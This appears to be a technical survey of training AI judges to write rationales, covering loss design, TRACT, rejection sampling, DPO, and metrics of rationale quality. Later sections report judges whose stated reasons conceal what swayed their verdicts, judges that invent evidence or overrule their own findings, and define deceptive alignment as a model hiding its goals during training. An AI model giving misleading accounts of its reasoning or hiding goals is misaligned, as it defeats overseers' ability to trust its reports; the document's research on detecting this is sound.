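In the second line, the verdict's probability doesn't depend on the rationale r. Learning to write rationales can still help, because training changes the model's weights. A model that learns to explain why an answer is inaccurate may also get better at detecting inaccuracy.

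When a judge writes its rationale before its verdict, a mistake early in the reasoning can lead to a wrong verdict. The judge in *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a mobile network security project, writes four scores and then a short rationale, so that the rationale doesn't influence the scores.

The cleanest test would train two judges on the same rationales, one with the rationale before the verdict and the other with it after. The closest experiments remove the rationale instead. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most prompted judges gave less consistent verdicts when they had to answer without explaining first. But consistent verdicts aren't necessarily right, and these judges had no special training.

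Two other projects tried the same thing with trained judges. Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to give reasons before its score. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, a project by much the same team as J4R, trained two judges called FARE on a mixture of examples with and without rationales. Both groups then asked their judges to skip the rationale:

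| Judge | Test | Rationale first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivedi and colleagues, fine-tuned | RewardBench | 69% | 69% |
| Trivedi and colleagues, after DPO | RewardBench | 76% | 74% |
| FARE, 8B | Five pairwise benchmarks | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| FARE, 20B | Five pairwise benchmarks | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| FARE, 8B | Finding the faulty step in a maths solution | 63.5 | 63.7 |
| FARE, 20B | Finding the faulty step in a maths solution | 84.4 | 73.3 |

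When judges chose between two answers, writing the reasons first improved scores by at most two points, and it made the smaller FARE judge worse on all five benchmarks. It made the larger judge much better at finding errors, but that comparison exaggerates the value of the rationale because the verdict-only prompt also removed the private reasoning that the judge's base model normally does before answering.

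A judge trained to reason before giving its verdict doesn't always use its reasons well. These results therefore weaken the argument that fine-tuned judges, such as the one Chen and colleagues compared with JudgeLRM, do badly because they give their verdict first.

### One verdict among 150 other tokens

When a judge is trained on a 150-token rationale and a one-token verdict, the verdict supplies only 0.66% of the terms in an unweighted loss. Its share of the loss itself can be even smaller. At the level of uncertainty that Chiang and colleagues measured, each rationale token adds about 2.05 to the loss, so the whole rationale adds about 308. If the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 50%, the verdict adds 0.69. Raising that probability to 100% would therefore lower the total loss by less than a 1% reduction in the loss on the teacher's wording would.

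The imbalance is less severe than these figures suggest. Much of the rationale's wording is unpredictable, so the judge soon stops improving on it but can still learn to predict the verdict. Some rationale tokens, such as "inaccurate" in a description of B, also nearly determine the verdict, so training on them trains the verdict too.

Trivedi and colleagues nevertheless blame the imbalance for one of their results. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data written by GPT-4, with and without the rationales. The judge trained without rationales scored 72% on RewardBench, and the judge trained with them scored 69%. Prompting the second judge to skip its rationale didn't recover the three points, so the damage probably happened in training, which fits their explanation. On BiGGen Bench, where judges score single answers, the judge trained with rationales did slightly better, with a correlation with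 human scores of 0.49 versus 0.47.

One remedy is to give the verdict more weight, though it would need a weight of 150 to match the rationale in this example. Another is to delete some of the rationales. Xu and colleagues removed them from 40% of the examples for the smaller FARE judge and 60% for the larger one, so in those examples the loss covered little besides the verdict. They tried removing between 30% and 70% of the rationales, and the average score on pairwise benchmarks moved by less than two points with no steady trend. Since every version had at least 30% verdict-only examples, the experiment doesn't show how much those examples helped.

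### TRACT: a loss designed for scores

TRACT, Chiang and colleagues' method, changes how the loss treats the score. Ordinary fine-tuning does not treat scores as numbers. Suppose the right score is 1. One judge gives a probability of 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 2, while another gives 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 5. The ordinary loss is 0.51 for both, although the second judge's mistakes are much larger.

TRACT first computes the judge's average score, ŷ = Σ k × p(k | q, r), where k runs from 1 to 5. Its loss is

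L = λ(ŷ − y)² − log p(r, y | q)

where y is the reference score and λ sets the weight of the new term (1 in the main experiments). The first judge's average is 1.4, for a squared error of 0.16. The second judge's is 2.6, for an error of 2.56, which is 16 times as large. The second part of the formula is the ordinary loss on the rationale and score.

Training has three steps:

1. **Learn from GPT-4.** Fine-tune the base model on GPT-4's rationales and scores, using this loss.
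2. **Write new rationales.** Have the resulting judge write its own rationale for each training example, then replace its score with the original reference score.
3. **Start again.** Return to the untrained base model and fine-tune it on the new rationales with the same loss.

Chiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 100,000 examples and measured the correlation between its scores and the reference scores on four test sets. In the table, "single" means the judge writes one score and "average" means the program computes ŷ.

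| Rationales in the final training data | Loss | Score used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | Single | 0.488 |
| GPT-4's | Ordinary | Single | 0.557 |
| None | Squared error | Average | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's | TRACT's | Average | 0.556 |
| The judge's own | Ordinary | Single | 0.521 |
| The judge's own | Ordinary | Average | 0.617 |
| The judge's own (full TRACT) | TRACT's | Average | 0.650 |
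| The judge's own, without starting again | TRACT's | Average | 0.515 |

GPT-4's rationales improved the judge by 0.069 with the ordinary loss, but made it worse by 0.067 with a loss that accounts for the score. With that second loss, only the judge's own rationales beat the version without rationales, by 0.027. The four main methods ranked in the same order with Llama-3.1-8B.

Much of TRACT's lead over ordinary rationale fine-tuning also comes from how the program reads the score. The fifth and sixth rows use the same training, but averaging raised the correlation from 0.521 to 0.617. Any developer with access to the model's probabilities can average scores this way without retraining.

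On RewardBench, where the judge scores two answers separately and the higher score wins, the version without rationales did better than TRACT (77.5% versus 73.6%). The benefit of rationales in TRACT is therefore small and depends on the task.

### Reading a teacher's reasons and using one's own

Chiang and colleagues also examined why GPT-4's rationales worked so poorly. When they gave the judge from the first step training examples with GPT-4's rationales, its scores had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.12 points. The error was 0.63 when the judge had to write its own rationales for the same examples. After the third step, the error was 0.45 with either the training rationales or new ones.

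The first judge had apparently learned to infer the score from GPT-4's text. This works in training, where the rationale makes the score almost obvious, but in use the judge has only its own, less reliable text. The final judge was trained on imperfect rationales paired with the right scores, so it could learn how much weight to give them. The first judge's problem affects imitation in general, because the training data has no examples of how to continue from the model's own mistakes.

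Training on the first judge's rationales produced a better judge than training on GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 rated its own slightly higher. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 gave 200 of its own rationales an average of 4.78 and 200 of the first judge's an average of 4.50.

However, retraining increased the training time from 50 to 100 hours on one graphics card, and it worked only when the researchers returned to the original model. When they used the two parts of the loss one after the other, the judge could no longer finish its rationales properly. In one case, it wrote "(Score 5)" halfway through but ended with a 4.

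### Who should write the rationales?

Human experts can supply reasons that don't depend on any model's habits, but their critiques are expensive, and people often find it hard to explain a preference, as Ye and colleagues point out. Rationales from a stronger model are much cheaper, but the judge may copy that model's errors. If the stronger model prefers the wrong answer, its rationale will train the judge to argue for that answer. Developers can discard every rationale whose verdict disagrees with a human label, as the *SpeechJudge* team did, but some of the remaining rationales will contain bad reasons for the right verdict.

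A third approach, used by Ye and colleagues, is to tell a model which answer in a pair is better and ask it to explain why. This produces a rationale for every pair, including those the model would have judged wrongly. But the model will justify a wrong label as readily as a right one. Ye and colleagues used this to obtain examples of bad judgements, by also giving the model the wrong label.

Readers can't easily spot such rationales by checking whether they make sense. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, annotators read a sample of judges' rationales in which about half of the verdicts were wrong. They found reasoning that contradicted the verdict in only 1.8% of the sample, so most of the wrong verdicts must have come with reasons that didn't openly contradict them.

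Training on rationales written with the label already known has another drawback, because the trained judge must write its own rationale without knowing the answer. If it has learned mainly how to defend a conclusion, it may choose one on weak grounds and defend it as confidently as a well-supported one.

### Keeping the judgements that came out right

The judge can also produce its own rationales, with labels used only to filter them. *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* does this by sampling several judgements and fine-tuning on those with the right verdict. Xu and colleagues chose it for FARE because a teacher's text differs from what the judge would write, and because reinforcement learning was too slow for their 2.5 million training examples. They repeated these steps for each new batch of data:

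1. The current judge writes four judgements of each example.
2. A program discards the judgements with wrong verdicts and keeps one of the others at random. If all four are wrong, it drops the example.
3. The program deletes the rationale from a fixed share of the kept judgements.
4. Fine-tuning on the result produces the judge for the next batch.

The filter doesn't check the reasons, so, like an outcome-only reward, it can accept a correct guess. Sampling four judgements per pair can make this worse. A judge that chooses between two answers at random has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of being right at least once in four tries, so almost every pair it guesses on still adds an example to the training data.

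In the previous section's example, half of the judge's reasoning was flawed, and so were 37% of the rewarded rationales. If the judge always reasons poorly on half the pairs and soundly on the rest, four judgements per pair will give at least one right verdict on 96% of the poorly reasoned pairs and on virtually all the others. The flawed share of rewarded rationales then rises to 49%, so the filter removes almost no flawed reasoning. If the judge instead mixes sound and poor reasoning on the same pair, the share stays at 37%.

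A program that checks only the verdict can keep a judgement with a faulty rationale, as an example from Con-J shows. In the problem, soldiers build 350 metres of a 2,000-metre line on each of three days and must finish in two more. The first answer gives the required rate as 700 metres a day, and the second gives the correct figure, 475. Con-J chose the second answer but described the first as "straightforward and accurate" in its rationale.

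GRPO would also reward a lucky guess, but it penalises wrong verdicts, which rejection sampling discards. Dropping pairs on which only one of the four verdicts is right would partly fix this, because nearly all of those correct verdicts would be lucky guesses in the example above. It would also remove some of the hardest examples, which Xu and colleagues put at the end of each batch. That ordering made little difference on pairwise benchmarks, but it raised the smaller judge's score for finding faulty steps from 53.4 to 58.0.

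Despite the weak filter, FARE produced strong judges. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 60.0% for the 70-billion-parameter J1. Its base model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 59.4%, so the training added about five points. Xu and colleagues also used about a hundred times as many examples as J1, so the result doesn't show that rejection sampling beats reinforcement learning on equal data. Most of their new data came from tasks with checkable answers, which have more reliable labels than matters of taste.

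### Learning from the failed judgements

Two methods first released in 2024 use the judgements that rejection sampling discards. Both pair a correct judgement with an incorrect one on the same example and train the judge with DPO to prefer the correct one.

For Con-J, Ye and colleagues had Qwen2-7B judge each pair of answers eight times, then added one judgement written with the right label in view and one written with the wrong label. They trained it on human preferences in three areas, with 120,000 examples for creative text and 50,000 each for maths and code:

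| Training | Creative text | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Fine-tuning on right judgements | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Right and wrong judgements, without the label-guided ones | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Full method | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Fine-tuning on correct judgements added less than two points in each area. Ye and colleagues explain this with the example "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" and the same sentence with the numbers swapped. Each sentence is correct for some pairs of answers. Fine-tuning can lower the loss by teaching the judge their shared wording without teaching it when to use each number. In DPO, the shared wording appears in both the preferred and the rejected judgement, so it largely cancels out and leaves the difference between them. FARE gained more from correct judgements alone, perhaps because it had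 far more data and its judgements came from a newly trained judge in each round.

Trivedi and colleagues found much the same with their Self-Rationalizing Evaluators. Their starting judge, fine-tuned on GPT-4's rationales, scored 68% on RewardBench in their main comparison. Fine-tuning it further on the best of ten of its own judgements left it at 67%, while two rounds of DPO raised it to 76%. Human annotators preferred the final judge's rationales to the first judge's in 55% of comparisons, a much smaller improvement than in its scores.

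Neither method selected judgements by the quality of their reasons, but both groups tested whether doing so would help. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade rationales that led to the right verdict, then trained one judge on 3,181 examples with high grades and another on the same number with lower grades. The judge trained on high-graded rationales was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the other. This suggests that training on better rationales helps, although the lower-graded examples may also have been harder. When Trivedi and colleagues selected judgements using the judge's own grades, RewardBench accuracy was 71%, four points lower than when they selected by the reference score. The judge tended to give better grades to judgements with higher scores.

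EvalPlanner followed in 2025 with the same kind of training, and J1 then moved to GRPO.

### Rationales that made a judge of stories worse

The clearest case of harm comes from creative writing. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and vote on each other's work. The better story in each pair had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later. In the original data it was also longer in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. They trained judges on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 newer ones:

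| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's rationales and the verdict | 72% |
| Label-only fine-tuning | 78% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 78% |

Adding rationales lowered the fine-tuned judge's score by six points, or about 150 of the test pairs. Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories. But the drop may come from the teacher, GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time. The judge trained on its rationales ended up close to that level. Training also had the two problems that TRACT tries to correct: a loss dominated by the wording of the rationales, and rationales written by another model. The experiment can't separate these possible causes. The gap might also shrink with model size, because larger judges trained on rationales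 did better, reaching 74% at best, while larger label-only judges did not.

Readers may also be unable to fully explain what they like. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and noticed that winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losing ones felt dry. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of such preferences people can put into words. They compared a model trained directly on texts and preferences with one given only the results of applying programs and written criteria to the texts, such as whether a paper uses suitable baselines. They also estimated how much any criteria they had missed would add.

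In coding, maths, law and journalism, the written criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. Community votes were harder to put into words than choices by editors or prize juries, and *LitBench*'s labels are community votes from a forum that Spangher and colleagues also studied. Spangher and colleagues also found that preference models that relied more on stated criteria lost more of the preferences those criteria missed. A judge that must base its verdict on a written rationale might have the same problem, but they didn't test rationale fine-tuning.

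Agreement with Reddit votes is also an imperfect measure of literary judgement. Fein and colleagues had their Bradley-Terry model rank new stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then asked 46 people to compare the stories it ranked highest and lowest for each prompt. The readers preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%. Much of what the model had learned from Reddit evidently didn't carry over to these stories. They didn't run this test on the judge with rationales, whose training might have carried over better.

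By contrast, *Beyond Correctness: Evaluating Subjective Writing Preferences Across Cultures* (October 2025), which is unrelated to the biomedical study with a similar title, found higher accuracy in models that reasoned in writing. Its benchmark has 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for length and free of factual and grammatical errors. Reward models that only output a score were right 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance, while generative reward models that reasoned in writing reached 81.8%. These were different models with different training, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result makes it hard to blame *LitBench*'s drop on written reasoning in general, and copying GPT-4.1's reviews may have caused it instead.

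## How well do a judge's reasons match its verdict?

A judge's reasons can be good or bad in three ways, but papers on judge training often use words such as "consistent", "aligned" and "faithful" without distinguishing between the three.

| Property | Question | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-rationale agreement | Do the reasons support the verdict? | The judge's own output |
| Match with experts | Do the reasons include the ones that human experts gave? | Experts' written reasons for the same pair |
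| Faithfulness | Did the reasons produce the verdict? | A second run with something changed |

The French Revolution judge's reason, that A has the better structure, supports its verdict for A but doesn't match the human expert's objection to B's inaccuracies. Another judge could pass both tests and still be unfaithful. Suppose it always picks the longer answer, then looks for faults in the other one and finds the inaccuracies. Its rationale supports the verdict and matches the expert's, but it chose the answer only for its length.

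The easiest property to check is whether a judge's reasons agree with its verdict. In *SageLM*, the GRPO judge's reasons disagreed with its verdict in 39% of the sampled outputs. Agreement is weak evidence of quality, though, because most of the wrong verdicts in *PRIMEAPE* came with reasons that didn't contradict them.

A rationale can also support its verdict only weakly. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a score called decision support. Each criterion, such as accuracy or clarity, has a weight and a value between −1 (strongest for B) and +1 (strongest for A), and the rationale limits what that value could be. The score depends on the worst case for the verdict that the rationale still allows. Suppose the verdict is A, accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, and the rationale shows that A is more accurate by at least 0.5. If the rationale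 doesn't mention clarity, its value could be as low as −1, so the worst case for A is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05. If the rationale says that both answers are equally clear, the worst case rises to 0.35.

Sun and colleagues score two other things separately: whether the evidence supports the rationale's claims, and whether the rationale covers the differences that matter. They argue that comparing a rationale with an expert's can't replace these checks, because a valid rationale may differ from the expert's, and one that resembles it may contain unsupported claims. Their scores don't require an expert, but they come from models that read the finished text, so they can't show whether the judge reached its verdict for other reasons.

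### How Rationale Consistency works

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced a metric for the second property, the match with experts. (The first author is Binghai Wang. Zongqi Wang led the team behind *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which supplied the French Revolution example.) Their metric, Rationale Consistency, is the share of the experts' reasons that the judge's rationale recovers:

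1. **Split the experts' comments into single points.** GPT-5 turns the evaluators' comments on a HelpSteer3 pair into a checklist of specific faults. It leaves out praise, vague remarks, repetition and statements that conflict. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs, with three to seven points each and an average of 4.37.
2. **Get the judge's reasons.** The judge lists its reasons in order of importance before it gives a verdict. Every judge must list the same number, such as five.
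3. **Compare the lists.** Another model scores how fully the judge's reasons express each expert point, from 0 to 1. Calling an answer illogical without saying where earns 0.
4. **Match one to one.** Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one expert point, so a single broad reason can't earn credit several times. The program chooses the matching with the highest total score.
5. **Take the share.** The total is divided by the number of expert points, and the results are averaged over all pairs.

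As a formula, with N pairs,

RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / Hₖ

where Sₖ is the total matching score for pair k and Hₖ is the number of expert points. In one example with three expert points, Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that a story had a dragon called Hinata, but not that the name clashed with an existing character's. This earned 0.25 for one point and nothing for the others, so its score for the pair was 0.25 / 3, or 8.3%.

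### Two judges, one verdict

A longer example compares two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. A user asks for powerful ads for "Tips", with the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offers three short ads that name the product. The experts preferred B, and so did both models, but their reasons had little in common:

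| Experts' point | Recovered by o3-mini | Recovered by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product name | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | No | No |
| A's ads are longer than 100 characters | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |
| **Rationale Consistency** | **0 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

o3-mini preferred B because it had emoji, clear labels for each option and a heading that promised ads under 100 characters. It relied on the heading instead of checking the lengths. (A's first slogan has 119 characters.) These reasons do support a verdict for B, so o3-mini passes on agreement.

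### Results for 19 models

Among the 19 models Binghai Wang and colleagues tested, those with more accurate verdicts generally recovered more of the experts' reasons, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro in verdict accuracy but fell well behind on reasons. The metric also separated GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, whose verdicts were similarly accurate.

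The best models scored only about 0.4. Newer models may do better, but it is unclear what a good score would be because the study gives no human score for comparison. Each checklist combines several people's comments, and no single person makes every point. For example, the checklist for a pair about the plot of the television series *Continuum* has four points. Going by the comments printed in the paper, one expert made two of these points and the other two experts made one each, so they would have scored 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. One example with abridged comments can't establish a human average, but it suggests that 0.4 may be closer to an individual expert's performance than it sounds.

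The researchers checked the metric's reliability in three ways:

- **The checklists.** They read 93 randomly chosen checklists and found that the points reflected the original comments.
- **The matching model.** They replaced Qwen3 Plus, which had compared the lists, with DeepSeek-R1. The two sets of scores were almost identical (R² = 0.983, with a typical difference of 0.006).
- **The subject and the experts.** They built a second benchmark of 207 pairs of creative writing with different annotators. It ranked the models in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

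The second check shows only that two models give the same average scores. Both could make the same mistakes, so it doesn't show that either matches reasons as a person would. The third check is better evidence because it used different texts and different people.

### How often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique

Zongqi Wang and colleagues measured the same problem differently. They took the HelpSteer3 pairs on which a judge gave the right verdict and asked how often its critique was flawed:

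| Judge | Flawed critiques among right verdicts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| RM-R1, 7B | 44.2% |

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, right answers with invalid working were very rare for every model tested. On HelpSteer3, almost all critiques that accompanied wrong verdicts were flawed.

RM-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, but this comparison doesn't show that the training caused its flaws, because RM-R1 is also probably much smaller than the other two models. A fair test would compare the same model before and after training.

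A "flawed" critique here is one that differs from the human critique, so it isn't necessarily wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the points from both critiques and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that match the human's with the share of the human's points that the judge also makes. If the human makes two points and the judge makes four, one of which matches, the shares are 1/4 and 1/2, and F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.33. In the paper's training experiments, a critique needs a score above 0.5 to count as sound, so this one would fail even if the judge's other three points were true.

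The researchers tested several versions of this method on 49 hand-labelled critiques. Gemini agreed with 45 of the labels when it compared only the main points with those of the human critique. It agreed with only 36 when asked directly whether the critique was correct, without seeing the human one. Agreement for GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, fell from 42 to 24. A rationale is therefore much easier to check when there are expert reasons to compare it with.

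With 49 cases, however, the best method's true error rate could be from about 3% to 19%, which is large compared with a measured rate of 26%. Gemini may also have come out best partly because it was marking its own critiques. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but the gap between mathematics and judging is too wide for them to explain.

### Good reasons that earn no credit

Both measures treat the experts' reasons as correct, but an expert may overlook a valid reason or take a debatable view. In the advertising example, the user wrote only "count limit 100", which the experts read as 100 characters per ad. If the user meant 100 words, A was within the limit, because its four slogans have about 65 words in total. A judge that read the request this way would lose credit even though its interpretation is reasonable.

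Splitting the comments into points can also remove valid reasons. In another pair, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and one answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe. A human evaluator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded the remark as extraneous. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair, it criticised the answer for suggesting Howe rather than Douglas Hurd, who was one of Thatcher's ministers. This reason received no credit, but GPT-5 scored 100% because its other reasons covered the whole checklist.

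The HelpSteer3 checklists contain only faults, which suits factual questions better than matters of taste. If readers prefer a story for its surprising twist, a list of faults may not include that strength. The creative writing benchmark does keep some strengths.

The number of reasons a judge gives also affects its score. Rationale Consistency measures only how many expert points the judge recovers, so a judge with no limit would gain by listing as many reasons as possible. Fixing the number prevents this, but a judge limited to five reasons can recover at most five of seven expert points, or 71%. A judge with only two good reasons has to add three more, and the metric doesn't penalise it if they are false. F1 does penalise extra points, including true ones that the expert left out.

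### A different meaning of "deceptive alignment"

Binghai Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for right verdicts with wrong reasons. They cite Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Carlsmith (2023), who use it in its usual sense, for a model that has different goals from its developers, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change those goals. Such a model hides its goals until it can act on them.

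o3-mini's praise for emoji is no evidence of a hidden goal. The model may simply have learned a shortcut, because tidy formatting often goes with the preferred answer. Rationale Consistency would also be a poor test for deceptive alignment in the usual sense. A judge that was hiding its goals would have every reason to write the explanations that experts expect, and could score highly, while an honest but careless judge could score zero.

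### Changing a label to test faithfulness

Rationale Consistency can't establish faithfulness either, because it only compares finished texts. To test faithfulness, researchers change the judge's input and run the judge again. If an irrelevant change alters the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale has left out a cause of the verdict.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories from *LitBench*. After each pair, they added invented labels, for example that one story dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, or that one author was educated and the other uneducated. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

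The table gives the results for stories. "Shift" is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the first story when the labels swapped places. "Mentioned" is the share of rationales that referred to the label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
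| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku strongly preferred whichever story had the 2025 label, but its rationales never gave the label as a reason. Across all the labels, verdicts shifted by an average of 23 points on stories and 18 on factual answers. These averages may understate the effect, since shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The rationales mentioned the label in 2% of cases for stories and 10% for factual answers. The labels therefore swayed verdicts more, and the rationales disclosed the labels less often, where quality had no checkable answer. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect.

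*The Silent Judge* (2025) earlier reported the same pattern for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their explanations cited the content of the answers and usually did not mention the label.

The output format limits what these results show about trained judges. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the chosen answer first and a short reason second, so the reason could not have influenced the choice and was at best an accurate report of it. A judge that reasons before its verdict might mention the label more often or rely on it less. The models also were not specially trained as judges, so the experiment does not test whether rationale fine-tuning or reinforcement learning produces more faithful reasons.

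### Does an unmentioned cause make a rationale unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. A rationale might leave out one cause and still give others that mattered. For example, the label "educated" could make a judge notice careful phrasing it would otherwise have missed. If that phrasing then decided the verdict, a rationale that praised it would be incomplete but would still give a real reason for the verdict.

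Mentioning a label in a rationale doesn't prove that the judge used it, because the judge may bring it up in order to dismiss it. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual questions, yet swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points.

Detecting whether a rationale admits to an influence is not simple either. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, GPT-4o matched human annotators' judgments on this 87% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 80%. When gpt-oss-20b classified a rationale as admitting an influence, the annotators agreed in only 36% of cases.

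In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) treat stable verdicts as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. They asked five small open models to judge pairs of summaries with the same meaning but different wording. A language model had written both summaries, but the prompt credited one of them to an older kind of program. The models gave a verdict with the labels reversed, then saw the correct labels. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases.

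Tapwal and colleagues then had the judges write notes with quotations and score the summaries using only those notes, which they could no longer edit. The rate of changed verdicts fell to between 5% and 22%. But when the labels were hidden, the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie under this procedure, compared with almost none under the ordinary prompt. A tie is the right verdict for two versions of the same summary, but the fall in changed verdicts may come from the judges calling more ties, so it doesn't show that the notes produced the verdicts.

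The same study reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. These figures are hard to accept because, by the paper's formula, they would make the two explanations nearly opposite in meaning, which is unlikely for two comments on the same summaries.

### Judges that find the evidence and overrule it

In November 2026, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested whether better evidence protects a judge from irrelevant cues (*Grounded but Not Immune*). Their judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to check another AI agent's work. The researchers first had each judge assess a piece of work three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

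The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of data into a new database, then failed the work in deference to the expert. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

Brown and colleagues had another model compare the judges' behaviour with and without the note. In 67% of the overturned verdicts from Claude Sonnet and 75% of those from Claude Opus, the judge had investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then sided with the note. In the other cases, the judges invented evidence or stopped investigating too early. Smaller judges made all three kinds of mistake.

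These failures are the reverse of the story-label case, because the explanation can be faithful without agreeing with the verdict. The judge's findings support one verdict, but it gives the other. If it writes that it is deferring to the expert, it has still stated the real cause of its verdict. A check for agreement would catch this problem, but an audit that looked only for unmentioned influences would miss it.

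Some deference is reasonable, because an expert's opinion is normally evidence and the judge had no way of knowing that the note was false. Deference is harder to defend once the judge has checked the facts for itself. The two Claude judges were somewhat more likely to give in when they had investigated for longer. The correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23), and difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

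### Changing the rationale or the model itself

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the rationale but not the input. For the French Revolution pair, a researcher could replace "B is inaccurate" with "A is inaccurate" and have the judge write only the verdict. If the judge still chose A, that sentence had little influence on the verdict.

In TRACT, Chiang and colleagues' judge scored much more accurately with GPT-4's rationales than with its own. In FARE, Xu and colleagues' judges compared answers about as well or better without a rationale. These results are indirect evidence, but they suggest that a judge can follow a rationale when it has one and doesn't always need one.

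Researchers can also alter a judge's internal activity at a chosen layer and check whether the verdict flips. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which describes such experiments, separates three questions: whether a preference can be read from the activity, whether changing the activity changes the verdict, and whether the judge used that signal to reach its verdict. The answers can differ. Across 39 judges, the amount of extra information a readout recovered was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how early in the network an intervention could flip the verdict. Even if a judge writes that it chose A because B is inaccurate, finding an internal signal of that inaccuracy would therefore not prove that it chose A for that reason.

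## Can reinforcement learning reward the rationale as well?

An outcome-only reward gives a good rationale and a bad one the same score if both lead to the right verdict. Several groups have tried to fix this by also rewarding the rationale. Most reward the judge for giving the same reasons as human experts, and one rewards it when the rationale supports the verdict. None rewards faithfulness, which would require testing whether the reasons produced the verdict. Rewarding agreement with the experts' reasons has usually improved the judge, but the gains range from almost nothing to nine points, and judges have learned new ways to exploit these rewards.

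### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

Binghai Wang and colleagues, who devised Rationale Consistency, also turned the idea into a training reward. As in the metric, a second model compares the judge's ranked reasons with the experts' checklist for the same pair. The judge then earns

R = V × AP

where V is 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. AP is average precision, a measure from research on search engines that rewards finding the right items and ranking them early:

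AP = (1/H) Σₖ P(k) × hit(k)

H is the number of expert points, hit(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match.

Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge lists five, two of which match the experts'. If the matches are at ranks 1 and 3, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision (AP) is (1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.42. If they are at ranks 4 and 5, AP is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. Both lists recover half of the experts' reasons, but the first scores more than twice as high because its matches are ranked higher.

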